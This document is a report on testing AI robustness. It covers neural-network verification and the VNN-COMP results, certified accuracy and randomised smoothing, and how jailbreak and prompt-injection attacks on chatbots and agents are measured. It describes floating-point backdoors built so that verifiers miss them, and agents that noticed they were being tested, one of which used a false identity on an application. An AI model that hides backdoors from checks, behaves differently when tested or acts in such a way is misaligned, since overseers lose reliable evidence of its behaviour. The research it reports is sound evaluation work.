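- If x₁ is at most x₂, then h₁ is zero and y equals h₂, which is at least 0.6.
- If x₁ is greater than x₂, then h₁ is simply x₁ − x₂. Since h₂ is also positive throughout, y = (x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 2(x₁ − x₂) = 3x₂ − x₁ − 1. The lowest possible value is 2.4 − 1.2 − 1 = 0.2.

The output y stays above zero in both parts, so the property is proved. The split helps because it fixes what each ReLU does, so the verifier can write y directly in terms of the inputs. For this network, interval bounds alone prove the property for changes smaller than 1/6, while the true limit is 1/4. With changes up to 0.3, the input (1.3, 0.7) is a counterexample, because it gives y = −0.2.

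A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and complete if it proves every property that is true. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete. Szász and colleagues point out that an attack program is complete but not sound if it reports "robust" whenever its search fails.

Branch and bound is the general form of the calculation above. The verifier computes a bound, splits the region if the bound is too loose, and repeats this for each part until it has settled them all. This can make a sound method complete, but each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so 30 of them can lead to about a billion. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every large network. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), verifiers for large networks therefore usually give up completeness and keep soundness.

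### The annual verification competition

Developers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. Its latest results come from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers ran thirteen tools on cloud machines of equal cost, with common file formats for the networks and the properties. The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. Time limits depended on the task, with 20 seconds per case for small sentence classifiers, 100 seconds for several sets of image classifiers, and an average of 20 minutes for the largest network.

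The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with tighter bounds than plain intervals. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of the cases came from the sentence classifiers, which have only about 4,000 parameters each, and it solved all of those. Without them its share is 91 percent. The results vary a good deal between tasks:

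| Networks | Parameters | Cases | Proved | Counterexamples | Undecided or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, a large photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Road-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

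Size alone is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. Some VGG-16 cases allow an attack to change only one pixel, while the transformers, which use the architecture behind today's language models, are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16 and much harder to verify. The designers of several tasks also removed cases that a simple method could prove. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing tools, but they don't predict how often verification would succeed on an ordinary product. No tool proved any of the cases for the road-sign classifiers.

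Verification has worked best on networks for aircraft collision avoidance. These networks have only five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, so a property can cover a range of flight situations, not just inputs close to one recorded example. When researchers first verified the networks, cases took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 cases within 116 seconds each.

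Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong, including missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955 wrong answers, which its developer blames on a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94, and the winner gave one. Vibecheck, the runner-up, gave none and solved 3,108 cases, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

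A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. Earlier competitions allowed a small numerical tolerance in this check, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required the input to lie exactly within the stated region and ran the network with fixed software versions. A test standard would need equally detailed rules.

An answer of "proved" is much harder to check. The organisers learn that it is wrong only if another tool finds a counterexample or the task's designers already know the right answer. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases and received full marks, while the winner reported 123. ACT had given ten wrong answers on other tasks. Nobody has refuted any of its 200 proofs, but the designers had already removed the cases that a strong attack could break, and they warn that this task may not expose unsound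 tools.

A better safeguard is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built such a checker for the verifier Marabou, and Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. With such proofs, a second laboratory could confirm a pass as easily as it can confirm a successful attack.

### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

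Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the label. It sets a lower limit on the true robust accuracy R, just as an attack sets an upper limit. If C is the certified accuracy and U is the share of inputs left undecided, then

$$C \le R \le C + U$$

Ladner and colleagues report results for six classifiers that their developers had trained to be easy to verify. For each classifier, the winning verifier spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test photographs. The table shows the five most relevant rows, with the leading model from the RobustBench leaderboard for comparison. Tiny ImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

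| Classifier | Limit per brightness value | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Certified accuracy | Upper limit on robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 35.92% |
| Tiny ImageNet, standard width | 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 30.17% |
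| CIFAR-10, RobustBench leader | 8/255 | 93.68% | none | 73.71% (under AutoAttack) |

In the third row, the true value lies within a range of 1.34 points, and no future attack can change that. Testing with attacks alone can't provide this guarantee, and its results depend far more on the laboratory's skill. In the first two rows, the ranges overlap, so they don't show which of the two classifiers is more robust. The standard classifier has the higher certified accuracy, but perhaps only because it is easier to verify.

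Certification currently requires giving up a lot of accuracy. At 8/255, the certified classifier mislabels about four in ten unaltered photographs. Even if it withstood attack in every undecided case, it would correctly label only half as many attacked photographs as the leaderboard model does under AutoAttack. However, the leaderboard model's accuracy under attack has no proven minimum. A regulator that insisted on certificates today would be asking buyers to accept a much less accurate classifier in return for that proven minimum.

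The loss of accuracy comes largely from the training method. In certified training, the developer computes bounds on the worst-case loss, usually with intervals, and adjusts the network to reduce them. This favours networks with tight bounds over networks that classify well. Kaulen and colleagues tuned several of these methods systematically and found that progress at larger limits has stalled and that the oldest method is still competitive at 8/255.

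They also found that developers commonly tune their settings on the same photographs they use for the final score. When the researchers tuned on separate photographs, the results were consistently worse. The proof for an individual photograph is valid either way, but after tuning on the test photographs, the share of them with a proof no longer predicts the share among new photographs. A testing laboratory would therefore have to keep its test photographs secret from the developer.

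Verification also takes a lot of computing time. For one group of CIFAR-10 classifiers at 2/255, it took 1,311 hours with a time limit of 1,000 seconds per photograph. Cutting the time limit to 100 seconds reduced the total to 208 hours and did not change how the classifiers compared. So a standard could set a fairly short time limit and count every undecided photograph as a failure.

### Randomised smoothing

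The verifiers described so far need access to the network's internals and scale poorly to large models. Randomised smoothing needs only the model's outputs, but it certifies a new classifier built around the original model. This classifier adds random noise to many copies of the photograph, runs the original model on each, and returns the most frequent label. A small change to the photograph barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it can only slightly change how often each label appears.

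Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the original model gives the winning label to a noisy copy with probability p. After an attacker changes the photograph by a distance d, this probability is still at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The label is certain to win as long as this value is above one half, which gives the certified radius:

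$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{lower}})$$

A laboratory can't know p exactly, so it uses a lower confidence bound on p. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes a typical set-up for CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.25, 10,000 noisy copies and 99.9 percent confidence. If the bound falls below one half, the classifier gives no answer. A bound of 0.9 requires about 9,100 of the 10,000 copies to receive the winning label. The inverse normal of 0.9 is about 1.28, so R is about 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

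Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker limited to 0.32 could change a single brightness value by about a third of the full range, or all 3,072 values by about one and a half steps each. Changing every value by the usual eight steps gives a distance of 1.74, far outside the certified radius. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the certified radius is only about 0.80. Stronger noise can extend the radius but makes the photographs harder to recognise.

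*Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, gives a version of the formula that also uses the votes for the runner-up:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{first}}) - \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{second}})\right)$$

Here the laboratory uses a lower bound for the top class's probability and an upper bound for the runner-up's. If the runner-up gets at most 2 percent in the example above, the radius grows from 0.32 to about 0.42. Two laboratories could therefore certify different radii from the same votes unless a standard specifies the formula.

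*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares earlier smoothing methods using another distance, the plain sum of all changes. The best of them on CIFAR-10 has a certified accuracy of 69.8 percent at a distance of 0.5, 43.7 percent at 2 and 29.2 percent at 3. These figures can't be compared with those in the previous table, because the two distances limit attackers differently. The same method gets only about 10 percent, no better than guessing among ten classes, when the original model hasn't been trained on noisy pictures. A maker therefore can't simply add smoothing to an existing product.

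The guarantee is also statistical, so at 99.9 percent confidence a test set of 10,000 photographs may contain about ten invalid certificates on average. The guarantee applies only if the product on sale takes the vote, which means running the model many times for every answer.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the stated region, which can be extremely small. One task in the competition concerns indoor robots whose cameras may shift by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by a four-thousandth of a degree. The best tools solved 99 of the 100 cases, but a camera on a working robot will move much further than those limits. An image certificate also applies only to one photograph and slight variations of it, so the proofs from the test set don't cover new pictures the camera takes.

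The specification may be wrong even if the proof is correct. In the competition's object-detection task, a network meets the requirement if at least one of its boxes still identifies the original object with enough confidence. A network could therefore pass even if it also reported several objects that weren't there. This would be a serious omission in a specification for a car's braking system, and no verifier would detect it.

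Most verifiers also assume that a network calculates with exact numbers, while real computers round. In common 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used rounding errors to show that two verifiers were unsound. Szász and colleagues built backdoors into networks using hidden units that detect how the computer calculates. One of these networks read 98.11 percent of handwritten digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit. Every verifier they tested missed at least two of the backdoors.

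An honest developer is unlikely to produce such a network, but a certificate is supposed to protect buyers from dishonest developers too. Szász and colleagues suggest that verifiers should assume a particular deployment environment and follow its exact order of operations and rounding rules. Another approach is to verify the program code itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of neural-network code with known correct verdicts for testing tools that do this. Either way, a certificate would have to name the hardware and software it covers, and a change to either would require a new certificate.

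Finally, a proof about a network doesn't cover the rest of the product, such as the camera in front of a classifier or the software that acts on its answer. Nor does it apply to a system that the network was trained to replace. One group of competition networks imitates a database index that originally consisted of several networks, with the first choosing which of the others to use. Verifiers couldn't easily handle that choice, so the designers trained a single large network to replace them all.

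### Language models

Certificates for language models would have to rule out jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. The first obstacle is the number of possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only query the model would, in the worst case, have to try them all. It could try fewer only if the set of prompts had a known structure, such as a formal grammar.

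Researchers have so far certified parts of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes proofs for GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that is tiny by today's standards. The proofs apply to individual early layers and cover attention, the mechanism that determines how much weight the model gives to each earlier token. They don't establish limits on what the whole model can write.

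The sentence classifiers in the competition are closer to practical use, since developers could place them in front of a chatbot as filters. One recognises medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier then checks a box drawn around the numbers for several rewordings of that sentence. Of the 1,080 boxes, 418 were proved to contain no counterexample, and the other 662 contained one. But a new rewording may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any real sentence. The proof also does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

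Smoothing looks more promising because it treats the model as a black box. However, *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that normally distributed noise makes no sense for tokens, since there is nothing a small fraction of the way from one word to the next. SmoothLLM, a well-known defence, instead changes random characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the answers are harmful. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives its certificate. If each of N altered copies independently fails to jailbreak the model with probability α, the defence holds with probability

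$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t} \alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

With ten copies, this probability is over 99 percent if α = 0.8 but only about 37 percent if α = 0.4. The certificate therefore depends heavily on α, which is calculated by assuming that an attack always fails once at least k of its characters have changed.

That is an assumption about the attacker, and *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that it rarely holds in practice. In experiments with two kinds of attack, success rates fell gradually as more characters changed, rather than dropping suddenly to zero. This is to be expected of attacks written in ordinary language, which remain readable with a few typing errors. The paper proposes a weaker assumption that allows a small chance of success, and estimates that chance from known attacks. The resulting guarantee is more realistic, but it may not hold against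 new kinds of attack.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) offers a theoretical analysis of such defences in general and reports good results against both established and adaptive attacks. Those results show only which attacks failed. To give the same kind of guarantee as for the two-input network above, the proof would have to cover every prompt within a stated limit, without assuming how the attack responds to altered characters. It would also need a precise definition of a harmful answer. SmoothLLM's certificate relies on a separate judging function to identify harmful answers, so errors in that function would weaken the guarantee even if the proof were flawless.

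## Measuring attacks on language models and agents

Nobody can yet prove that a whole language model resists attack, so testers have to attack it and count the successes. They do the same with image classifiers, but the counting is much harder for language models. Text has no agreed measure of a small change, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and rewriting every word can preserve it. Attackers also usually have no reason to keep the change small, since someone typing to a chatbot can write whatever they like.

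There is also no correct label to compare the output with, and people disagree about whether a vague half-answer to a dangerous question is harmful.

Agents, which are language models that use tools to do things like read files, send emails or make payments, add another difficulty. An attacker can target an agent without talking to it, by planting instructions in a web page or document that it will read. Researchers usually call this prompt injection and keep "jailbreak" for attacks by the user, but the terms overlap. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, quotes a forthcoming update to an ISO/IEC standard that treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. According to the same text, nobody can prevent jailbreaks completely, so a test has to measure how often they succeed.

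### What the attack success rate counts

The usual measure is the attack success rate, but the name is misleading. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rate normally gives the share of the attacker's goals that were met, and one goal may have taken many attacks. Suppose a tester tries 50 wordings of each of 100 forbidden requests and gets one harmful answer to each of 40 requests. The published rate would be 40 percent, although only 40 of the 5,000 attempts (0.8 percent) worked.

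Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as success, which requests attackers might make, and the conditions they work under. Two rates can be meaningfully compared if the underlying probabilities are comparable and the experiments measure them validly. Studies of jailbreaks often make invalid comparisons, similar to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

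A robustness claim for a chatbot therefore has to spell out different things from a claim for a classifier. Here is one with invented figures:

> Version 4.1 of this chatbot, with its filters and settings as sold, gives a forbidden answer to at most 2 percent of the requests in a stated collection. The attacker sees only the replies and may make 100 attempts at each request. The attacker succeeds with a request if two trained readers, applying a stated rubric, agree that at least one reply is forbidden.

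Under the claim, the attacker can use any wording but has a limited number of attempts and sees only the model's replies. The readers judge whether an attack succeeded, in place of a comparison with a correct label.

Measurements of attacks can mislead if the requests used in the test are not actually harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests that another team had written to match the usage policies of large AI companies. Without any attack, the models in that team's study complied with 31 to 52 percent of the requests overall, and with 80 to 94 percent in some categories. But the list included questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully, which the policies do not forbid on any reasonable reading. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The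 other team had concluded that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were especially vulnerable in this category, but the models may have just been answering permitted questions.

### How many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Two laboratories could therefore correctly report 1 percent and 63 percent for the same chatbot, if one measures success per attempt and the other per 100 attempts.

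Nobody can reliably convert a failure rate for single attempts into one for repeated attempts, because the average does not show how the risk is spread across requests. For example, two chatbots could both fail in 1 percent of single attempts. The first has a 1 percent chance of failing each time it receives any request. The second always fails on one request in a hundred and never on the rest. After 100 attempts at each request, the first has failed at least once on about 63 percent of the requests and the second on only 1 percent. A laboratory has to record the result of every attempt at every request to tell them apart.

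Chouldechova and colleagues found this flaw in a published comparison. Researchers had reported a success rate of 89 percent for their own attack and 31 percent for an established rival on the same model. Their attack collected 392 replies to each request and picked the most promising one, while the rival had only one reply. Even an attack with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98 percent of the time. The figures are therefore no sound evidence that the new attack was better.

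A fairer baseline is to repeat the original request without any attack. On one version of Llama 2, an older Meta model, repeating each of the 160 requests discussed above 50 times with high randomness produced at least one apparent success for 83 percent of them. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the earlier study reached 88 percent, and many of the others stayed below 60. The two studies used different judges, and part of the 83 percent presumably comes from harmless requests on the list. Still, a test that allows many attempts should measure how much of its result comes from repetition alone.

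Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, also affects single-attempt and repeated-attempt success rates differently. Chouldechova and colleagues tried 49 combinations of output settings. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20 percent except at the highest temperatures, but the rate over 49 attempts rose with temperature because more requests had a small chance of success rather than practically no chance. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), by Seah, Zheng and colleagues, reports that South Korea's AI safety institute found no significant effect of temperature on one agent's average safety score. An average of this kind could easily miss a rise in success over repeated attempts, which matters to a persistent attacker.

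The same arithmetic applies to ordinary tasks. If a chatbot answers each version of an easy question correctly 97 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets ten versions in a row right only about 74 percent of the time. A buyer worried about attackers needs to know how often the chatbot gets every version right, because an attacker can wait for a single error.

Besides temperature, a developer's hidden instructions, the maximum length of a reply and the filters around a model can all change the result. A laboratory that tests the model on its own is therefore testing a different product from the one customers use.

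### Who judges the answers

A person can read a few hundred answers, but large tests usually leave the verdict to another language model. If α is the true success rate, the rate that a fallible judge reports is, on average,

$$\text{reported rate} = (1 - \text{FN})\,\alpha + \text{FP}\,(1 - \alpha)$$

Here FN is the share of real successes that the judge misses, and FP is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts as successes. Take a judge with 10 percent false negatives and 5 percent false positives, and a chatbot whose true rate is 2 percent:

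$$0.90 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98 = 0.067$$

The judge's measured attack success rate is 6.7 percent, and nearly three quarters of the successes it counts are mistakes. If the developer then cuts the true rate from 2 percent to 1 percent, the measured rate falls only to about 5.9 percent, so the improvement looks trivial.

A laboratory that knows the judge's error rates can solve the equation for α:

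$$\alpha = \frac{\text{reported rate} - \text{FP}}{1 - \text{FN} - \text{FP}}$$

When attacks rarely succeed, a small error in the assumed false positive rate can greatly distort the corrected result. If the false positive rate is 6 percent but the laboratory assumes 5 percent, it will estimate a true attack success rate of 2 percent as 3.2 percent. Estimating the false positive rate to within one percentage point requires about 1,800 human-labelled harmless answers.

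Repeated attempts make the problem much worse. Suppose a perfectly safe chatbot answers each request 100 times, and the judge independently mistakes 5 percent of the answers for successful attacks. The judge will report at least one "success" for 99.4 percent of the requests. A laboratory that allows many attempts therefore needs people, or a second, stricter procedure, to check every reported success.

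The same judge can also bias comparisons between products, even when it is equally accurate on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true success rate of 50 percent. The judge is 80 percent accurate on each, yet reports 46 percent for one and 60 percent for the other. These figures imply that it recognises 76 percent of real successes on the first system and counts 16 percent of failures as successes. On the second, the rates are 90 and 30 percent. In practice, one research team found that its judges often misclassified a particular safe behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. A laboratory therefore has to measure the judge's errors separately for each product and each kind of attack.

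Language models that judge test results can have high error rates. Seah and colleagues describe a test of AI agents run by institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Commission. Two language models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people judged the same cases. Depending on the language, one model disagreed with the people in 15 to 36 percent of cases and the other in 23 to 41 percent. The models were usually too lenient. In one task, a user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the models treated the request as harmless. In Mandarin, however, both models were stricter than the people.

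The human verdicts aren't a perfect reference either. The annotators sometimes disagreed about the same case, and some marked difficult cases as impossible to assess while others chose a pass or a fail. For instance, they disagreed about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. A standard would have to answer such questions in its rubric, because better training for annotators won't settle them if the rules don't.

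When one laboratory shares altered photographs that fooled a classifier, another can confirm the errors by comparing labels. To confirm an attack on a chatbot, the second laboratory has to read the conversation and agree that the answer was harmful.

### How many trials

A chatbot that fails in 1 percent of attempts has a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, of resisting all 300 independent attempts in a test. At the usual 95 percent confidence, a test with no failures in 300 attempts therefore rules out only failure rates above about 1 percent. As a rule of thumb, this limit is 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure. At a failure rate of 1 percent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

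A rule that allows no failures in 300 trials would also reject many good products. It would reject a chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent, half the rate that the test can exclude, about 78 percent of the time. Running more trials and allowing a small number of failures would separate good products from bad ones more reliably.

The trials have to be independent, and often they aren't. If a laboratory tests 30 requests in ten wordings each, a chatbot that refuses the first wording of a request will probably refuse many of the others. With a correlation of 0.5 between results for wordings of the same request, the 300 trials provide about as much information as 55 independent ones. If no attack succeeds, the laboratory can then rule out only success rates above about 5 percent.

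A related question is whether the result applies only to the requests in the test or also to similar ones. NIST addresses this in AI 800-3, a report on the statistics of AI benchmarks that it published in February 2026. The report uses generalised linear mixed models, which estimate the differences between tasks along with the differences between AI systems. In a simple version, the probability p that system i succeeds at task j follows

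$$\log \frac{p_{ij}}{1 - p_{ij}} = \theta_i - b_j$$

where θ is the system's ability and b the task's difficulty. The analyst treats the tasks as a sample from a larger population. Running the same 30 tasks again and again then reduces the uncertainty about those tasks, but not the uncertainty that comes from having chosen only 30.

NIST applied the method to 22 language models on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and found that it often gave more precise estimates of uncertainty than current techniques. For attacks, θ could stand for a system's vulnerability and b for the difficulty of a harmful request, but the method still assumes that the requests represent those a real attacker would make. That assumption is much harder to justify when the attacker looks for unusual requests.

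### The jailbreak benchmarks

In 2024 researchers published two benchmarks that tried to make such measurements comparable. HarmBench, by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, gave different teams a common set of 510 harmful behaviours to try to elicit, with a fixed procedure and a trained judge. It compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. In its tests, the measured success rate of attacks fell as the model's answers got longer, which Chouldechova and colleagues think may reflect the judge's errors.

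StrongREJECT, by Souly, Lu and colleagues, addressed answers that do not refuse but contain nothing useful. Its judge records whether the model refused and rates the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing} - 2}{8}$$

A rambling answer rated lowest on both scales scores zero, although a judge that checked only for refusals would have counted it as a successful attack. Souly and colleagues found that many earlier studies had greatly overstated how well their jailbreaks worked, and that attacks which got past a model's refusals often also made its answers less competent.

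MLCommons' AILuminate Jailbreak v0.5 is closer to an industry standard, though MLCommons still calls it a draft release. It covers text prompts and prompts that combine text with an image. The tester first measures how safely a system answers hazardous prompts without an attack, then applies publicly known attacks and measures it again under the same grading rules. The drop in the score is called the resilience gap. A tuned group of AI models grades the answers. All 39 models in the trial scored worse under attack. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* gives the results without naming the systems, so buyers can't use them to choose a product.

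If the judge makes the same errors in both rounds, its false positives cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other, and the gap measured by the judge in the earlier example would be 85 percent of the true gap. But some attacks produce confused or invented answers that judges readily mistake for successes, and then the errors don't cancel. A poor product can also have a small gap. A system whose safety score falls from 60 to 55 has a smaller gap than one that falls from 95 to 85, but it is less safe both before and after the attack. A standard would have to set limits on the score under attack as well as on the gap.

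A fixed list of public attacks is easy to repeat, but developers can prepare for it. As with image classifiers, a defence that withstands familiar attacks can still fail against an attack designed to defeat it. *The Attacker Moves Second* found in 2025 that adaptive attackers defeated most of the published language-model defences it examined.

Attack success rates also depend on the length of the conversation. Cisco (2026), which sells security products, notes that HarmBench and AILuminate test a single exchange, whereas a real user can continue the conversation. In its own tests, the attack success rates for one exchange and for several differed by up to 35 percentage points in one direction (Amazon's Nova Lite) and 55 in the other (Google's Gemini 3 Pro), so no single correction could convert one rate into the other.

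Another approach is to measure the cost of a successful attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) presents a ranking by the research organisation FAR.AI. It tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. Cost is more meaningful to a buyer than a success rate, and using it avoids the arbitrary choice of 10 or 100 attempts. However, the result still depends on the testers' skill. If they need 1,000 dollars, a better attacker may need 50, so the measured cost is only an upper limit on the lowest possible cost, just as a classifier's measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on its true robust accuracy.

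### Agents that fail for other reasons

Testers have to separate an agent's security from its competence. An agent that can't open a file will never obey the malicious instructions inside it, and an agent that refuses every task is secure but useless. AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark for prompt injection by Debenedetti and colleagues, therefore measures how often an agent completes the user's task with and without an attack, and how often the attacker's goal is achieved.

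The joint exercise that Seah and colleagues describe drew on AgentDojo and seven other sets of tasks to test two agents for fraud and for leaking sensitive information. Some tasks came from a malicious user. In others, a harmless user asked the agent to read something that contained planted instructions, or gave it an unclear request that it could easily carry out unsafely. Refusing was the right response to a malicious user but counted as a failure when the user was harmless. Averaged over nine languages, one agent passed about 46 percent of the tasks and the other about 23 percent.

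These averages are hard to interpret. In the tasks with an unclear request, an agent could fail either because it leaked a password or because it couldn't operate a tool, and in English about 30 percent of the harmless tasks ended in execution failures. France's institute concluded that a single pass rate for such different situations means very little. The averages are also imprecise because each agent faced 156 tasks per language, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points either way at a pass rate of 50 percent.

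The results in Farsi show how incompetence can look like security. When the user was harmless, both agents appeared safer in Farsi than in English, whether or not someone had planted malicious instructions. Canada's institute suspected that the agents were worse at following instructions in Farsi, where it also saw many more tool failures. It expects them to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. If so, an agent that passes today could fail after an update that improves it in every other respect.

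Faults in the test itself can have the same effect. In a separate part of the exercise, two agents tried to solve cybersecurity puzzles. Searches of the records found signs of trouble with the test computer, such as missing files or failed connections, in 13 percent of one agent's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's. In one puzzle, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Each agent solved about half of the 79 puzzles in one collection on some attempts but not on others (39 for one agent and 45 for the other). A laboratory that ran each puzzle once would have recorded many of these puzzles as simply solved or unsolved.

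### What happens when laboratories run the same test

The joint exercises began with a much simpler comparison. In Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the institutes of Singapore, the UK and the US describe how they ran the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. None of the three benchmarks involved attacks. The table shows the two on which all three institutes reported results, in percent:

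| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, first results | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| School mathematics, after correction | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

Although the mathematics questions have definite answers and the institutes had agreed on the general method, their first results differed by more than six points. When they compared code and records, they found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answer in different ways. After they resolved these differences, the gap shrank to 1.6 points.

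In reading comprehension, the institutes deliberately gave the model different instructions. The standard deviation between their three results, the σ_L of the interlaboratory formula, is about 4.7 points. That is more than ten times the uncertainty of 0.3 to 0.4 points that the UK and US institutes gave for their own figures, so the choice of instructions affected the results far more than measurement error within each institute. This test involved no attackers or disputed judgements, so results from tests of attacks will probably vary more.

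The later exercise on agents can't show how far several laboratories would disagree if each attacked the same agent with its own staff, because the institutes sensibly shared the work. Singapore ran the main leakage and fraud tests for all the participants, who then annotated the results in their own languages. In the cybersecurity part, the institutes divided the settings to be varied among themselves.

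Official guidance doesn't yet fill the gap. On 30 January 2026, NIST announced AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks for language models, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It took comments until 31 March. The draft covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run the tests and report the results. It is voluntary and sets no pass marks.

*Best Practice* (2026), the institutes' own guidance, published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still cited AI 800-2 as a draft. It recommends using the same scoring rules and judges for every model in a comparison, and checking automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It allows instructions to differ between models when the aim is to measure each model's best performance. It also warns that automation can lead testers to measure whatever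 is easy to score automatically. It does not cover adversarial testing, most of the problems specific to agents, or the interpretation of results.

NIST has since published two drafts on related subjects, but neither is a test method for attacks. The first, published in November 2026, is a vocabulary of attacks on agents, which NIST (2026) describes as a basis for other standards. Later that month, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST invited comments on how to measure how much AI helps people carry out tasks. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is now the US government's term for AI.)

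### Models that recognise a test

A language model may respond differently when its input looks like a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use by asking them to classify 1,000 prompts and records of conversations drawn from both. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, below the human comparison group at 0.92. The models did better on records of agents at work than on ordinary chats. Much more capable models have appeared since, so the score is a poor guide to what current ones can do.

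The experiment measured whether models could recognise a test when asked. In the joint exercise, some agents mentioned the test unprompted. Seah and colleagues found at least two such cases for one agent and at least five for the other among the English tasks. In one case, the agent created a false identity and used it to fill in an official application, then described its actions as a simulation and advised using such simulations responsibly. These counts are minimums, because a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

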